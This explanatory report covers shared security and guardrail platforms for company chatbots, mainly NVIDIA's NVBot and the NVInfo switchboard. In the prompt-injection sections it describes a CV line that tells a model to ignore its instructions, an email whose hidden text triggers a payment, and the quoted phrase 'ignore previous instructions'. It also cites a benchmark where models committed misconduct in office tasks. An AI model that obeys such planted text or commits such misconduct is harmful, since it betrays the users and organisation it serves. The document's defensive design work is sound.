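# Shared guardrail and security platforms for company chatbots, and the risk of duplicated or inconsistent safety work

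## What a company chatbot needs in order to be safe

A company chatbot is a program that answers employees' questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Large organisations often run many of these bots. A *departmental bot* serves one department or subject, such as HR benefits or IT help. Each one needs a login, rules about who may see which document, filters for harmful or confidential content, and a way for its makers to find out when it goes wrong.

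Each department can build all of that for itself, or the organisation can run a *shared platform*, with common software and staff that supply these functions to many bots. Departments that build separately repeat each other's work, and some bots tend to end up better protected than others. A shared platform avoids the repeated work, but one mistake in it can affect every bot that uses it. It is easier to judge which functions to share once it is clear what each one does, and a single question to a bot can involve all of them.

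### One question, from login to log

Suppose Anna, an employee, asks the HR bot, "How much parental leave do I have?" The model was probably not trained on the company's leave policy. Many company bots therefore use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches the company's documents when a question comes in and gives the model the passages it finds. Much of the work happens earlier, when the software copies the policy pages, cuts them into short passages and files them in an index. *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* (Akkiraju, Xu et al., 2024) describes three bots built at the chip maker NVIDIA and lists fifteen points in a RAG pipeline where poor tuning can lead to wrong, invented or irrelevant answers.

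Anna's question contains the word "I", so the bot must first establish who is asking, a step called *authentication*. A password is partial proof of identity, and a second proof, such as a code on a phone, helps if someone has stolen the password. Microsoft warns that applications with their own lists of usernames and passwords create a lot of administrative work whenever people join or leave. If one team forgets to close the account of someone who has left, that person can keep questioning the team's bot. The usual remedy is a central identity provider, which confirms identities for all the applications, so Anna signs in only once.

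*Authorisation* then decides what Anna may see or do. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a decision to grant access, which software typically makes from a person's attributes. In Anna's case, these might be her department or grade. She may read the leave policy and her own leave balance, but not a colleague's. A bot can identify Anna correctly and still fail at authorisation, for example by showing her the chief executive's contract.

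Most of the authorisation happens inside the document search. A protected document carries an *access control list* (ACL), which records who may open it. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes the steps in one commercial search service. The chatbot sends Anna's query with a token that identifies her. The service looks up the groups she belongs to, builds a filter from her identity and memberships, compares it with the permissions on the indexed documents, and returns only those she may open. If it cannot evaluate the permissions, it returns an error and no results. The model receives the results only after this filtering, so it cannot quote passages that were kept out of its prompt.

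The filter works only if the permission lists are current and correct. The index holds a copy of each document's permissions, and gia_mondragon (2025), in *Announcing enterprise-grade, Microsoft Entra-based document-level security in Azure AI Search*, a Microsoft blog post, tells developers to expect that copy to differ from the original between updates. Someone who lost access this morning may still find the file this afternoon. Sometimes the original list is also wrong. A salary spreadsheet that somebody opened to the whole company by mistake can go unread for years because nobody knows where to look, until a good search engine finds it. Akkiraju and colleagues recognised this danger at NVIDIA, which began classifying documents by sensitivity and keeping the sensitive ones away from chatbots.

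Rules of that sort belong to *data loss prevention* (DLP), which stops software from processing labelled or sensitive information or sending it where it should not go. An ACL determines whether Anna may open a file, but a DLP rule can keep that file out of the chatbot even though she is allowed to open it. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) lists DLP beside identity and authorisation among the conventional controls to put around a model. These techniques overlap in practice. For example, Microsoft also lets its search service check each document's sensitivity label and withhold documents whose label bars the user from reading them.

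Next the bot assembles the *prompt*, the text that the model will read. It starts with the *system prompt*, standing instructions such as "answer only from the passages below", followed by the passages and Anna's question. This makes the bot vulnerable to *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone words a question, or plants text in a document, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its developers'. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve an interview. The leave bot has the same weakness if it searches a wiki that any employee can edit.

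A *guardrail* is a check outside the model that inspects a question or an answer and allows, changes or blocks it. In AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, an *input guardrail* examines the question first. If it blocks the question, the user gets a prepared refusal and the system discards the model's work. Otherwise, an *output guardrail* examines the answer and may block it, mask the sensitive parts or pass it on unchanged. Both checks are necessary because a harmless question can lead to a harmful answer. Anna's question is harmless, but a retrieved passage might mention a colleague's medical leave, and only a check after the search can catch that. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* adds three more places for a check: on the retrieved passages, on the course of a conversation over several turns, and on any action the model tries to take through other software.

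The answer may also give the wrong number. The model may read "16 weeks" in the policy and write "20", or the index may hold last year's policy. A guardrail can compare the answer with the retrieved passages, and a citation lets Anna check the source herself. Akkiraju and colleagues recommend that the software build citations from the passages it retrieved, because a model that writes its own can invent them. Neither control helps if the indexed page is outdated; it has to be replaced with the current version.

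Guardrails also produce *false positives*, which are harmless questions or answers that they block or alter. For example, a filter meant to stop graphic medical content might block an employee's question about leave after a stillbirth. These filters usually score a text and act when the score passes a threshold, and no single threshold suits every department. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025) explains that a lower threshold catches more problems but flags more safe content, while a higher one lets some risks through.

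Finally, the bot writes a log. David C advises recording enough to recognise suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every call to other software, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. But such a log is sensitive. Anyone who reads Anna's question may learn that she is pregnant, perhaps before she has told her manager, so the log needs its own access list.

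### Why an instruction to the model is a weak control

A developer can keep an HR bot from disclosing salaries by writing "never reveal another employee's salary" in the system prompt. This takes a minute and often works. NVIDIA's team first wrote many guardrails into the prompts of its bot for general company knowledge, but found that not all models followed them consistently. The team then moved the checks into separate software that runs before and after the model.

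David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why better wording does not cure prompt injection. Databases once suffered from a similar attack, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that data could not run as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because it receives instructions, policy pages and questions as one stream of text and predicts the next piece from it. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

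It is harder to establish how much harm prompt injection does in practice. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranked it first again in August 2026. OWASP (2026) says the new edition is based on thousands of real AI security incidents of all kinds, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection. The ranking seems to reflect practitioners' fears as much as their incident counts. This uncertainty matters less than it might for chatbot design, because the remedy, keeping important decisions out of the model, also protects against models that merely forget an instruction.

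OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that nobody should use a system prompt as a security control, and that authorisation in particular must happen outside the model, in a predictable and auditable way. The 2026 edition is slightly softer. It says hidden instructions should not be the *sole* control for authorisation or policy, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP.

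Checks outside the model can still fail. An ACL filter applies a fixed rule consistently, but a filter for abusive language or injected instructions is often another trained model that makes its own errors. A list of forbidden phrases is no more reliable, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. David C puts more weight on limiting what a deceived model can do. He recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a bot that reads CVs from strangers should not be able to book interviews.

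### Guardrails and gateways

Vendors use the word "guardrail" loosely. Krantz and Jonker, writing for IBM, include policies, access controls, encryption and logging, so the term covers almost every safety measure. The narrower sense above is more useful here because it separates a check from the place where it runs.

A *gateway* is a service through which bots must send their calls to language models, so that the organisation can check, log and charge for those calls. Microsoft's *AI gateway in Azure API Management* lists the gateway's tasks as controlling access to models, spreading the load among them, logging, and managing each application's quota. A gateway that does only this will log a leak without stopping it. A guardrail can run inside a single bot without a gateway, but another team may then leave it out of its own bot. Gateways and guardrails work well together. Microsoft lets customers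 attach automatic content moderation to the gateway, and Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a setup in which a team defines its guardrails once and the gateway enforces them on the calls that AI agents make to other software.

In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) propose putting a single enforcement point between users and every LLM application. It would handle network limits, identity, the format and meaning of messages, and the history of the conversation. The paper's definitions are useful, and so is its list of responses short of an outright block: mask part of an answer, redirect the user to a safe reply, or let the message through and alert someone. However, all seven authors work at NeuralTrust, a company that sells an AI gateway, and they take their definition of "AI gateway"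 from its product page. The EU funded the work. The paper proposes ways to measure added delay and error rates but reports no measurements to support its case for a new layer of software.

Any gateway is also limited in what it can repair. If the search has already fetched a file that Anna isn't allowed to open, an ordinary gateway receives only a prompt containing the file's text. It can detect that the text looks like a salary table, but it can't determine whose table it is or whether Anna may read it unless it also receives that information.

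### What a platform can supply

NVIDIA built a common platform after its first three bots so that teams would not repeat this work. A platform can take over some functions and leave others with the departments:

- Guardrails. The platform offers ready-made filters for personal data, abusive language or injected instructions, and each team chooses settings instead of writing filters.
- Login. The platform connects every bot to the central identity provider.
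- Access rules. The platform passes the employee's identity to the search and removes what she may not see. Without such help, gia_mondragon writes, developers of RAG applications usually end up "writing a second security system in parallel" with the one that already protects the files, and have to edit it when roles change. (Microsoft sells the alternative, but the chore is real enough.)
- Monitoring. The platform records questions, retrieved passages, prompts and answers. When Anna gets a wrong figure, developers can then see whether the search fetched the wrong page or the model misread the right one.
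- Feedback. The platform gives Anna a button for reporting the wrong figure and sends the report to someone who can correct the bot.
- Testing. The platform keeps sets of questions with known answers, along with known attacks, and runs them after every change. Akkiraju and colleagues call for a full retest whenever anyone alters a prompt, since small changes of wording can shift a model's behaviour. They also caution against leaving the marking entirely to another LLM, which brings its own biases.

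### Duplication, inconsistency and justified variation

*Duplication* means several teams build and maintain the same control separately. *Inconsistency* means bots treat the same request, user and data differently without a reason the organisation would endorse. If there is such a reason, the difference is *justified variation*.

Suppose Anna, a senior engineer, asks two company chatbots what senior engineers there earn. The HR bot shows her the pay band for her grade, because its job is to explain pay to staff. The public-relations bot drafts press statements that may end up in a newspaper, so it gives only the company's published sentence on pay. The bots' different purposes justify the different answers. Now suppose the public-relations team has loaded the full salary spreadsheet into its bot for a report on the gender pay gap and never connected the access list. When Anna asks for her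 colleagues' salaries, the HR bot refuses but the public-relations bot discloses them, and their different purposes don't justify this. The problem is worse in a company with a *switchboard*, where one front chatbot passes each question to a specialised bot, because Anna may not know which bot answered her.

Duplication and inconsistency often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The two teams could each write a salary filter from the same two-page policy and test it on the same hundred questions. They would duplicate the work, both initially and whenever the policy changed, but Anna would get the same treatment from both bots. The teams could instead share one filter that scores each passage from 0 to 1 for personal data. HR masks everything above 0.5, while the public-relations team has raised its threshold to 0.9 to reduce false positives. If a passage containing a colleague's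 salary scores 0.7, the HR bot masks it but the public-relations bot shows it to Anna, even though both use the same filter.

Vendrell Farreny and colleagues claim that organisations struggle to keep policies consistent without centralised security, which is plausible but incomplete. Central software removes duplicated work almost by definition, but consistency also depends on who may change the settings and whether every bot's documents pass through the same access check.

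A shared platform also spreads both errors and corrections to the teams that use it. Two 2025 preview versions of Microsoft's document search returned every document, including protected ones, when an application presented its own valid credentials but no token for the user. Any team that failed to check for the missing token could have shown employees anything in the index. In November 2025 Microsoft changed all versions that support access lists so that the same request returns no protected content, which also fixed the problem for teams that had never noticed it.

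## NVIDIA's common platform for three chatbots

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a company that wanted a chatbot had to script its conversations and train it to recognise each kind of request. Akkiraju and colleagues at NVIDIA recall that those bots were fragile and could at best repeat passages from existing documents. Language models removed much of that labour, so departments began to build their own bots, but the safety work remained. In a 2024 paper, the NVIDIA team gave an early description of the problem of duplicating that work, which they had run into themselves. They summarise their advice as FACTS, which stands for content freshness, architectures, cost, testing and security.

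### Three bots with different documents

| Bot | Subject | Documents | Access lists | Stage in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVInfo | General company knowledge | About 500 million (over 7 terabytes), from SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and other systems | Yes | Early-access testing |
| NVHelp | IT help and HR benefits | About 2,000 help articles and benefits pages | Yes | In regular use |
| Scout | Company earnings | About 4,000 public items, such as news, blogs and filings with the US financial regulator | No | In regular use |

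Scout answers employees' questions, such as what NVIDIA's revenue was over the past three years, from public documents, so it has no access lists. Its main danger is a wrong answer. A single search couldn't handle questions that compare four quarters and ask what caused the changes, so the team built an agent that splits such questions into parts.

NVHelp and NVInfo both follow access lists, but NVInfo covers far more documents. At a minute per document, one person could check the permissions on everything in NVHelp within a working week, while checking NVInfo would take about 950 years without a break. NVInfo therefore has to rely on permissions that employees set over the years in half a dozen systems, each of which defines group membership differently.

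A single access rule for all three bots would make little sense. Applying Scout's rules to NVInfo would let any employee read any file, while applying NVInfo's rules to Scout would make Scout's developers maintain permission checks on press releases. These differences are justified, and a common platform has to allow for them.

### What teams choose and what they share

NVIDIA called its platform NVBot. Akkiraju and colleagues did not want each team to repeat the work on security, guardrails, authentication, prompts, user interfaces, feedback collection, usage reports, monitoring and evaluation. Some of this is ordinary product work that a company might want to share even if its bots posed no danger. They say the platform grew out of building the three bots, but they also describe all three as running on it, so the team presumably moved its early work onto the platform.

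Each team chooses its own language model, agents, answer-scoring software, *vector database* and *embedding model*. The vector database stores passages so that a search can match them by meaning, and the embedding model turns text into the numbers that the database compares. The platform supplies common components for security, guardrails, authentication, authorisation, the user interface and monitoring. Teams can contribute prompts, workflows, guardrails and specially trained models for others to use.

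Some of the components that teams choose themselves also do safety work. NVInfo's vector database, a commercial product, enforces the chatbot's access lists, and the team picked it for that ability. Scout uses an open-source database and has no access lists to enforce. If a new HR team copied Scout's set-up because it was cheaper, the common login would still identify each employee, but the search might return files that the employee isn't allowed to open unless the team wrote its own filter. NVBot could prevent this by requiring bots with protected documents to use databases that enforce access lists, but Akkiraju and colleagues don't say whether it did.

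### Files that nobody meant to share

A search by meaning can find a wrongly shared file that a keyword search would miss. For example, a manager might save a plan for job cuts in a folder open to all staff. If the file is called "Reorg_v4" and uses the term "role reductions", an employee who types "layoffs" into the old intranet search won't find it. But if she asks a chatbot that searches by meaning whether her team is safe, it can match her question to the plan and summarise it for her.

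Other improvements to the search can also expose such files. The NVIDIA team found that vector search matched the names of people, places and companies poorly, and got better results by combining it with keyword search. This makes it easier for an employee to find the right project page, but also to find a colleague's stray performance review by searching for the colleague's name.

For NVInfo, NVIDIA's team supplemented the company-wide classification of documents with the search product's own ability to classify sensitive data and filter it out during retrieval. The team also added guardrails for any sensitive data that got through. Akkiraju and colleagues recommend putting data governance in order before a bot goes live. This seems right, because restricting access later can't undo a disclosure, such as an employee reading the plan for job cuts.

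At this scale the classification has to be largely automatic, and the paper gives no error rate. If software missed one sensitive file per 100,000 documents, an illustrative figure, it would miss 5,000 in a collection of 500 million. Classification also doesn't prevent answers from losing the context of their source, another risk the team noticed. A bot may quote a sentence from a rejected proposal that contains nothing secret but looks like current policy out of context.

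### A record of every call

A chatbot that uses an outside vendor's model sends company text to that vendor. The NVIDIA team advises companies with such chatbots to route the calls through an internal gateway. NVIDIA's own gateway logs what goes to the model and what comes back, restricts who can read those logs, and manages subscriptions and costs. The team had noticed that expenses build up unseen when many groups try out different models.

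A common log helps most after something has gone wrong. If the security staff discover that the plan for job cuts was open to everyone, they can search one log for its text to find which bots sent it to a model. With separate logs, they would first have to find out which teams had kept them.

Full logs also conflict with privacy. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA paper about improving NVInfo, reports that company policy restricted the storage of complete question-and-answer pairs, which limited error analysis. A company may keep a full record for auditors that the people who repair the bot cannot use. Unless one policy covers both uses, each team will make up its own.

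### From instructions to separate checks

NVInfo's developers moved many guardrails out of the prompt because models followed them inconsistently. This weakness is more serious in NVBot, which lets teams choose their model. A team may word an instruction carefully and test it on one model, then lose that guardrail by switching to a cheaper model that often ignores it, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

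Akkiraju and colleagues give no failure rates, but outside evidence supports them. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and twenty simple rules to an adventure game's system prompt, each requiring a particular text under a particular condition. Nobody attacked the models or gave them conflicting orders. The five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number grew. Real prompts that the researchers took from two public chatbot collections contained 5.1 such rules on average, and an HR bot could easily need more.

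Those models are now old, and newer ones do better but still make mistakes on company work. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 current models on 41 office tasks, each with a feature that might lead a model into misconduct, such as a comment falsely stating that the company had already approved a customer's credit. The four best models committed violations in 22 to 24% of the runs they answered. The tasks were designed to provoke misconduct, so these rates are probably much higher than a company would see in ordinary use.

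NVIDIA used NeMo Guardrails, its own open-source toolkit, for the checks before and after the model. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as an intermediary layer with its own programming language, which developers use to set the limits of a conversation. Such a layer suits a shared platform because the same rule can run with whichever model a team has picked. The NVIDIA team's table of recommended remedies also includes prompt instructions about personal data and sensitive workforce matters.

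A check that runs outside the prompt can still be inaccurate. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares several ways of enforcing a written policy on agents that act through other software. Giving the agent the policy cut violations sharply but left many errors. When general-purpose models served as outside guards, 10 to 17% of attacks still succeeded. A guard trained for the task reduced this to about 8%, which was 40 to 44% lower than the rate for agents that were given the policy and enforced it themselves. This implies that roughly 13 to 15% of attacks succeeded against those agents, so the general-purpose guards were not clearly better than giving the agent the policy. NVIDIA's bots mostly answered questions and did not take actions, so the figures may not apply to them, but they do suggest that a platform team has to test its guardrails as carefully as its prompts.

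### Who reviews a borrowed guardrail?

The platform lets teams contribute "tested" guardrails for others to adopt. Akkiraju and colleagues don't say who tests them or which chatbot's questions are used in the tests.

A guardrail that suits one bot can be wrong for another. The NVHelp team might contribute a filter that masks any salary next to a person's name, which is sensible for HR questions. If Scout adopts it, Scout may withhold what NVIDIA's chief executive earned last year, although the company has to publish the figure. A guardrail that checks too little is more dangerous. Scout's developers might contribute a filter for abusive language that doesn't check for personal data, since their documents are public. NVInfo's developers might then see a tested guardrail in the catalogue and assume that it covers privacy.

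Retrieved documents can change a guardrail's verdict even when its purpose stays the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five models acting as guardrails judged 6,795 harmful questions, first on their own and then with five related Wikipedia passages attached. The passages were harmless and should not have affected the verdict, but it changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct decision into a wrong one. Adding just one passage caused most of this effect. When the same models judged answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

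The ranking of the guardrails also depended on whether they checked questions or answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five on questions but the most stable of the three in its family on answers. These were general filters tested on openly harmful questions, so a salary filter at NVIDIA may have different rates. Even so, a team adopting a guardrail would be unwise to rely on a test that its contributor ran with other documents or at another point in the pipeline.

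A useful review would test the guardrail on the adopting bot's own questions and passages, including harmless ones it should let through. Someone would also have to be responsible for the guardrail afterwards. Otherwise, if the HR team rewrites its pay policy after the guardrail's author has changed jobs, Scout's developers won't know whom to ask.

A shared platform also needs a decision on how to handle updates. If each team takes its own copy of a guardrail, it can adapt that copy but won't receive later corrections. OpenAI's *How NVIDIA scales expertise with ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes an NVIDIA employee sharing a workflow for planning conferences, which colleagues in other regions customise. That does little harm for conference planning, but each customised copy of a guardrail would be another control to maintain, and teams would be duplicating work again.

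If all the bots instead run one version, corrections and bad edits reach them all at once. Shukla and colleagues advise releasing changes to small groups of users first and preparing a way to undo them, since a mistake in NVInfo could affect more than 30,000 people. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, a newer design for agents, has companies keep their policies in a version-control system and send them out as signed bundles through a controlled release channel. A signature can show that nobody altered a rule in transit, but a person still has to judge whether the rule suits an HR bot.

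The platform team may not want to do the reviewing. In an NVIDIA profile, Sidney Knowles, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, says her team likes to build shared foundations and then "get out of the way as fast as possible". This is reasonable for a small team with dozens of projects, but it leaves the reviewing to somebody else.

### What the paper measured

Akkiraju and colleagues report one set of measurements, comparing the quality and speed of answers from GPT-4 and several open models to about 245 NVHelp questions. The open model Llama3-70B did well on several aspects of quality at an acceptable speed. These results help a team choose a model, but they don't show whether NVBot saved work or prevented leaks. The paper has no count of hours or incidents before and after the platform, and no test in which the same employee put the same question to several bots.

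There are other reasons for caution. NVInfo, the bot with the most to protect, was still in early-access testing, so the whole workforce had not yet tested its access controls. The team and NVIDIA's internal security testers were still preparing sets of attack questions. All the authors worked for NVIDIA, which makes the guardrail software they recommend. Their account of duplicated work is believable without an experiment, since three separate bots need three logins unless somebody connects them to one. Independent tests by Mu and colleagues support their account of prompts. The claim that a common platform makes bots safer rests on the team's judgement.

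NVIDIA's later history suggests that not every bot will use a common platform just because the company offers one. *Lessons Learned from Building an AI Sales Assistant* describes another internal NVIDIA bot with its own document database, chat interface and link to customer records. The post never mentions NVBot, and it lists stronger data security among future improvements. The sales bot may still have used some of the common components, since a short engineering post could easily leave them out.

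In a later and clearer account, NVIDIA says employees across the company had been building their own chatbots and agents, and the IT department wanted to limit "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without its approval. The department was moving hundreds of AI workflows onto one platform with shared security, compliance and privacy safeguards, connected to more than 1.1 billion documents. NVIDIA credits its agents with more than 30 years of engineering work in one year, but doesn't say how much safety work the common platform saved.

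## How NVIDIA's chatbot sends questions to specialised bots

When a company has dozens of chatbots, its employees have to work out which one to ask. In 2024 Akkiraju and colleagues considered whether a company should build one general bot, many specialised ones or a mixture, and favoured the mixture. In one such mixture, the switchboard, a component called the *router* chooses a specialised bot for each question that reaches the front bot.

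### Separate bots, one general bot or a switchboard

Suppose Anna wants to know how much parental leave she has. With separate bots, she has to find the HR bot herself, but she knows whose bot she is using, and the HR team controls every local rule that applies to her question. With one general bot, she doesn't have to search, but the same settings have to suit questions about pay, café menus and press statements, so loosening a filter for HR questions loosens it for all the others.

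A switchboard gives Anna one place to ask and lets each department keep its own documents and rules. Akkiraju and colleagues add that several teams can develop their bots at the same time. But the switchboard can send a question to the wrong bot, and information about who Anna is can get lost when it passes her question on.

Engineers tried similar designs before ChatGPT. In *One Agent To Rule Them All*, Clarke, Peper and colleagues (2022) put a single front end on 19 commercial assistants, including Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, and compared two ways of choosing among them. Choosing an assistant from the question alone gave a correct answer at most 61.9% of the time. Sending the question to all 19 and choosing the best reply raised this to 83.6%. Both figures cover only questions that at least one assistant could answer. The first method performed poorly on subjects that several assistants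 covered, such as directions and travel suggestions.

The second method makes the user wait for the slowest assistant and, in a company, would also send every question to every department's bot. If Anna mentioned that she was pregnant, even the café bot's log might record it. NVIDIA's router uses the first method. Employees would probably welcome either kind of router, since *One Agent Too Many* (2024) reports that users significantly preferred a single front end to choosing an assistant themselves.

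### A question about vacation in Canada

By October 2025 NVInfo, NVIDIA's bot for general company knowledge, worked as a switchboard. It served more than 30,000 employees, though only about 800 used it in a typical week. Shukla and colleagues describe a router that passes each question to one of seven "experts", which cover:

- company finances
- IT help and HR benefits
- pages on the company intranet
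- public holidays in each region
- café menus
- people and reporting lines
- company policies

One employee asked, "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" The router sent the question to the holiday expert, which has calendars of public holidays. The answer was in the vacation policy, which belongs to the policies expert, so the holiday expert replied that it didn't have enough information.

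That failure was fairly harmless because the employee could see that something had gone wrong. The holiday expert might instead have counted Canada's public holidays and presented the total as the vacation allowance, leaving the employee with a wrong number and little reason to doubt it.

Some questions can correctly go to more than one bot. Shukla and colleagues instructed a language model that checks the router's decisions to accept either the benefits expert or the policies expert for a question about carrying over unused vacation days. If two such bots have different guardrails, two employees can ask the same question and get different treatment even though the router has made no mistake. A shared platform should prevent this kind of inconsistency, which measuring routing accuracy can't detect.

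NVInfo's users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In the first three months they gave 1,224 ratings, of which 495 were negative. The team traced 26 of the negative ratings (5.25%) to the router. At about 2,000 questions a week, NVInfo would have received roughly 26,000 questions in that time, so the 26 known routing errors affected about 0.1% of them.

The true error rate is probably higher, since users rated fewer than one answer in twenty and can't easily tell when a fluent answer came from the wrong bot. Ratings are even less likely to reveal leaks, because an employee who asks about pay and receives a colleague's salary may find the answer useful and may not want to draw attention to it.

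The software can also distort a question after routing it correctly. NVInfo rewrites questions to improve its document search, and Shukla and colleagues estimate that bad rewriting caused about 3.2% of the complaints. For example, an employee in the Netherlands asked when payday was, and the software searched for pay dates in the United States. A guardrail that checks only the employee's original words would miss anything the rewriting adds. Still, more than 90% of the complaints had other causes, so better routing alone wouldn't have helped most of the dissatisfied users.

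### A smaller router with the same score

NVInfo's router was originally Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That is large for a choice among seven options, so the team wanted to replace it with a version about a tenth the size. The smaller version would need examples of questions paired with the right expert.

To find the old router's mistakes, the team had another language model review its choices. The reviewer marked 140 as wrong, but only 32 really were. Shukla and colleagues say it detected routing errors with 77% accuracy, but by these counts 77% is the share of its alarms that were false. (They also give two totals for routing errors among the negative ratings, 26 and 32, without reconciling them.)

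The team added the 32 corrected examples to 729 others and removed duplicates, leaving 685 questions. It used 60% for training and 40%, or about 274, for testing. It then *fine-tuned* the smaller model, or trained it further on examples of one task. The team used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged, so it needs much less computing power than full retraining.

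| Router | Correct choices | Time per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original 70B model | 96% | 0.26 seconds |
| 8B model, no tuning | 14% | 0.08 seconds |
| 8B model, prompt-tuned | 86% | 0.08 seconds |
| 8B model, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 seconds |
| 3B and 1B models, fine-tuned | 94% | Not reported |

Before fine-tuning, the small model did about as well as picking one of the seven experts at random, but afterwards it matched the large model and took 70% less time. Employees would hardly notice the difference in speed, because a full answer from NVInfo took about 12 seconds, but a smaller model is cheaper to run.

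If the test resembled real traffic, a 4% error rate would mean about 80 misrouted questions in a week with 2,000. The test had only 274 questions, so allowing for chance, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 93% to 98%, which would mean roughly 45 to 140 misrouted questions a week.

The test may also have been too easy. There were as many original examples as positive ratings (729), so the examples were presumably questions that users thought NVInfo had answered well. The old router's 32 known mistakes would then make up about 4% of the data, which could explain why it scored 96%. If so, the test mostly shows that the new router can reproduce the old one's good choices at lower cost, and is much weaker evidence of how either handles unfamiliar questions.

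An overall score also doesn't show which questions the router misdirects. Sending 80 questions about lunch to the holiday expert would hardly matter, but sending one report of harassment to the IT expert could do real harm. Shukla and colleagues noticed that the router did worse on some rare types of question because it had few examples of them. A company should therefore test rare but sensitive subjects separately, even if they barely affect the average.

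### Guardrails around the router

A company whose chatbot routes questions to specialised bots can put guardrails before the router, inside each bot or after the answer. Wherever it puts them, some have to work even when the router picks the wrong bot.

A guardrail before the router checks every question in one place. It can stop a prompt injection typed by an employee or mask a password pasted by accident. However, it runs before a bot is chosen or any documents are retrieved, so it can't apply a department's local rules. It also has to let through any question that one of the bots might legitimately need to answer. For instance, the HR bot must accept questions about miscarriage and sexual harassment, so the first guardrail can't block those subjects entirely.

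Guardrails inside each bot can apply rules specific to that bot, such as allowing medical language in the HR bot, and can check the passages it retrieves. But each guardrail covers only the questions that reach its bot.

A final guardrail can apply the same checks to every answer, whichever bot wrote it. It is well suited to catching bank details or private addresses, which few bots should ever disclose. But it can't undo an action a bot has already taken, such as sending an email. Like a gateway, it also can't check whether a user is allowed to see a salary unless it receives the user's identity.

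Suppose an employee writes that a colleague keeps sending her sexual messages on the company's chat app. The HR bot has a local rule to accept such language, explain the complaints procedure and offer a confidential adviser. But the router picks the IT bot because the question mentions the app. The IT bot's filter for sexual language works as its team designed it and blocks the message, so the employee receives a refusal intended for people who misuse the bot.

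Sending a question to the wrong bot can also weaken privacy protection. The HR bot might remove health details from its log, while the café bot keeps everything because its developers expected questions about food. If the router sends Anna's question about leave after a difficult birth to the café bot, anyone with access to the café bot's log can read it.

A baseline that applies on every route would prevent the second failure, for example by removing health details from all logs. To address the first, a specialised bot that receives a question outside its subject could return it to the router or ask the employee which department she wants. In the Canadian case, the holiday expert had already detected that it lacked the information, so the software could have tried the policies expert before replying. Sending sensitive test questions to every bot, including those that should never receive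 them, would also help.

### The confused deputy

A specialised bot can apply Anna's permissions only if it receives her identity along with her question, so better routing wouldn't solve the problem of access.

Suppose Anna signs in to the front bot and asks what her colleague Ben earns. The front bot also serves HR staff, so the company has given its account access to the whole pay database. The bot uses that account to pass Anna's question to the HR bot. The HR bot's search confirms that the front bot may read Ben's salary and returns the figure. Anna receives information she has no right to see, even though she attacked nothing and the login, routing and access check all worked correctly.

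Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy problem*. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that prepares code for a computer to run, could write debugging notes to a file the user chose. It also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for the notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

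According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers added a command to switch between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the file receiving the notes, and he had none for the billing file.

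The front bot in Anna's case has the same two sources of authority. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can judge an agent's action without its context, because the same database query may be legitimate or not depending on who started it. They record users' permissions separately from the agent's, so that a check can determine whether a particular user may see a particular item.

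Prompt injection makes the problem worse because it can let an outsider act with the front bot's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one such case. A user asks a front agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains hidden text that requests a payment. The front agent passes the request to a finance agent without specifying that the user's task was read-only. The payment software receives a valid credential and pays. It correctly identifies the agent that called it but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

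The software has to pass along the user's identity in a form that the model can't alter, so the identity system should issue a signed token that is sent outside the prompt. If the identity were just a line in the prompt, such as "this question comes from Anna in engineering", Anna could type that she is the head of HR. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a standard that lets the identity system issue a new token at each handoff, recording whom the next bot is acting for.

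Passing Anna's full permissions to every bot would still be risky, because an attacker who took over the café bot could use her token to open her HR file. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore want each handoff to narrow the permissions, so the café bot would receive a token that opens only menus.

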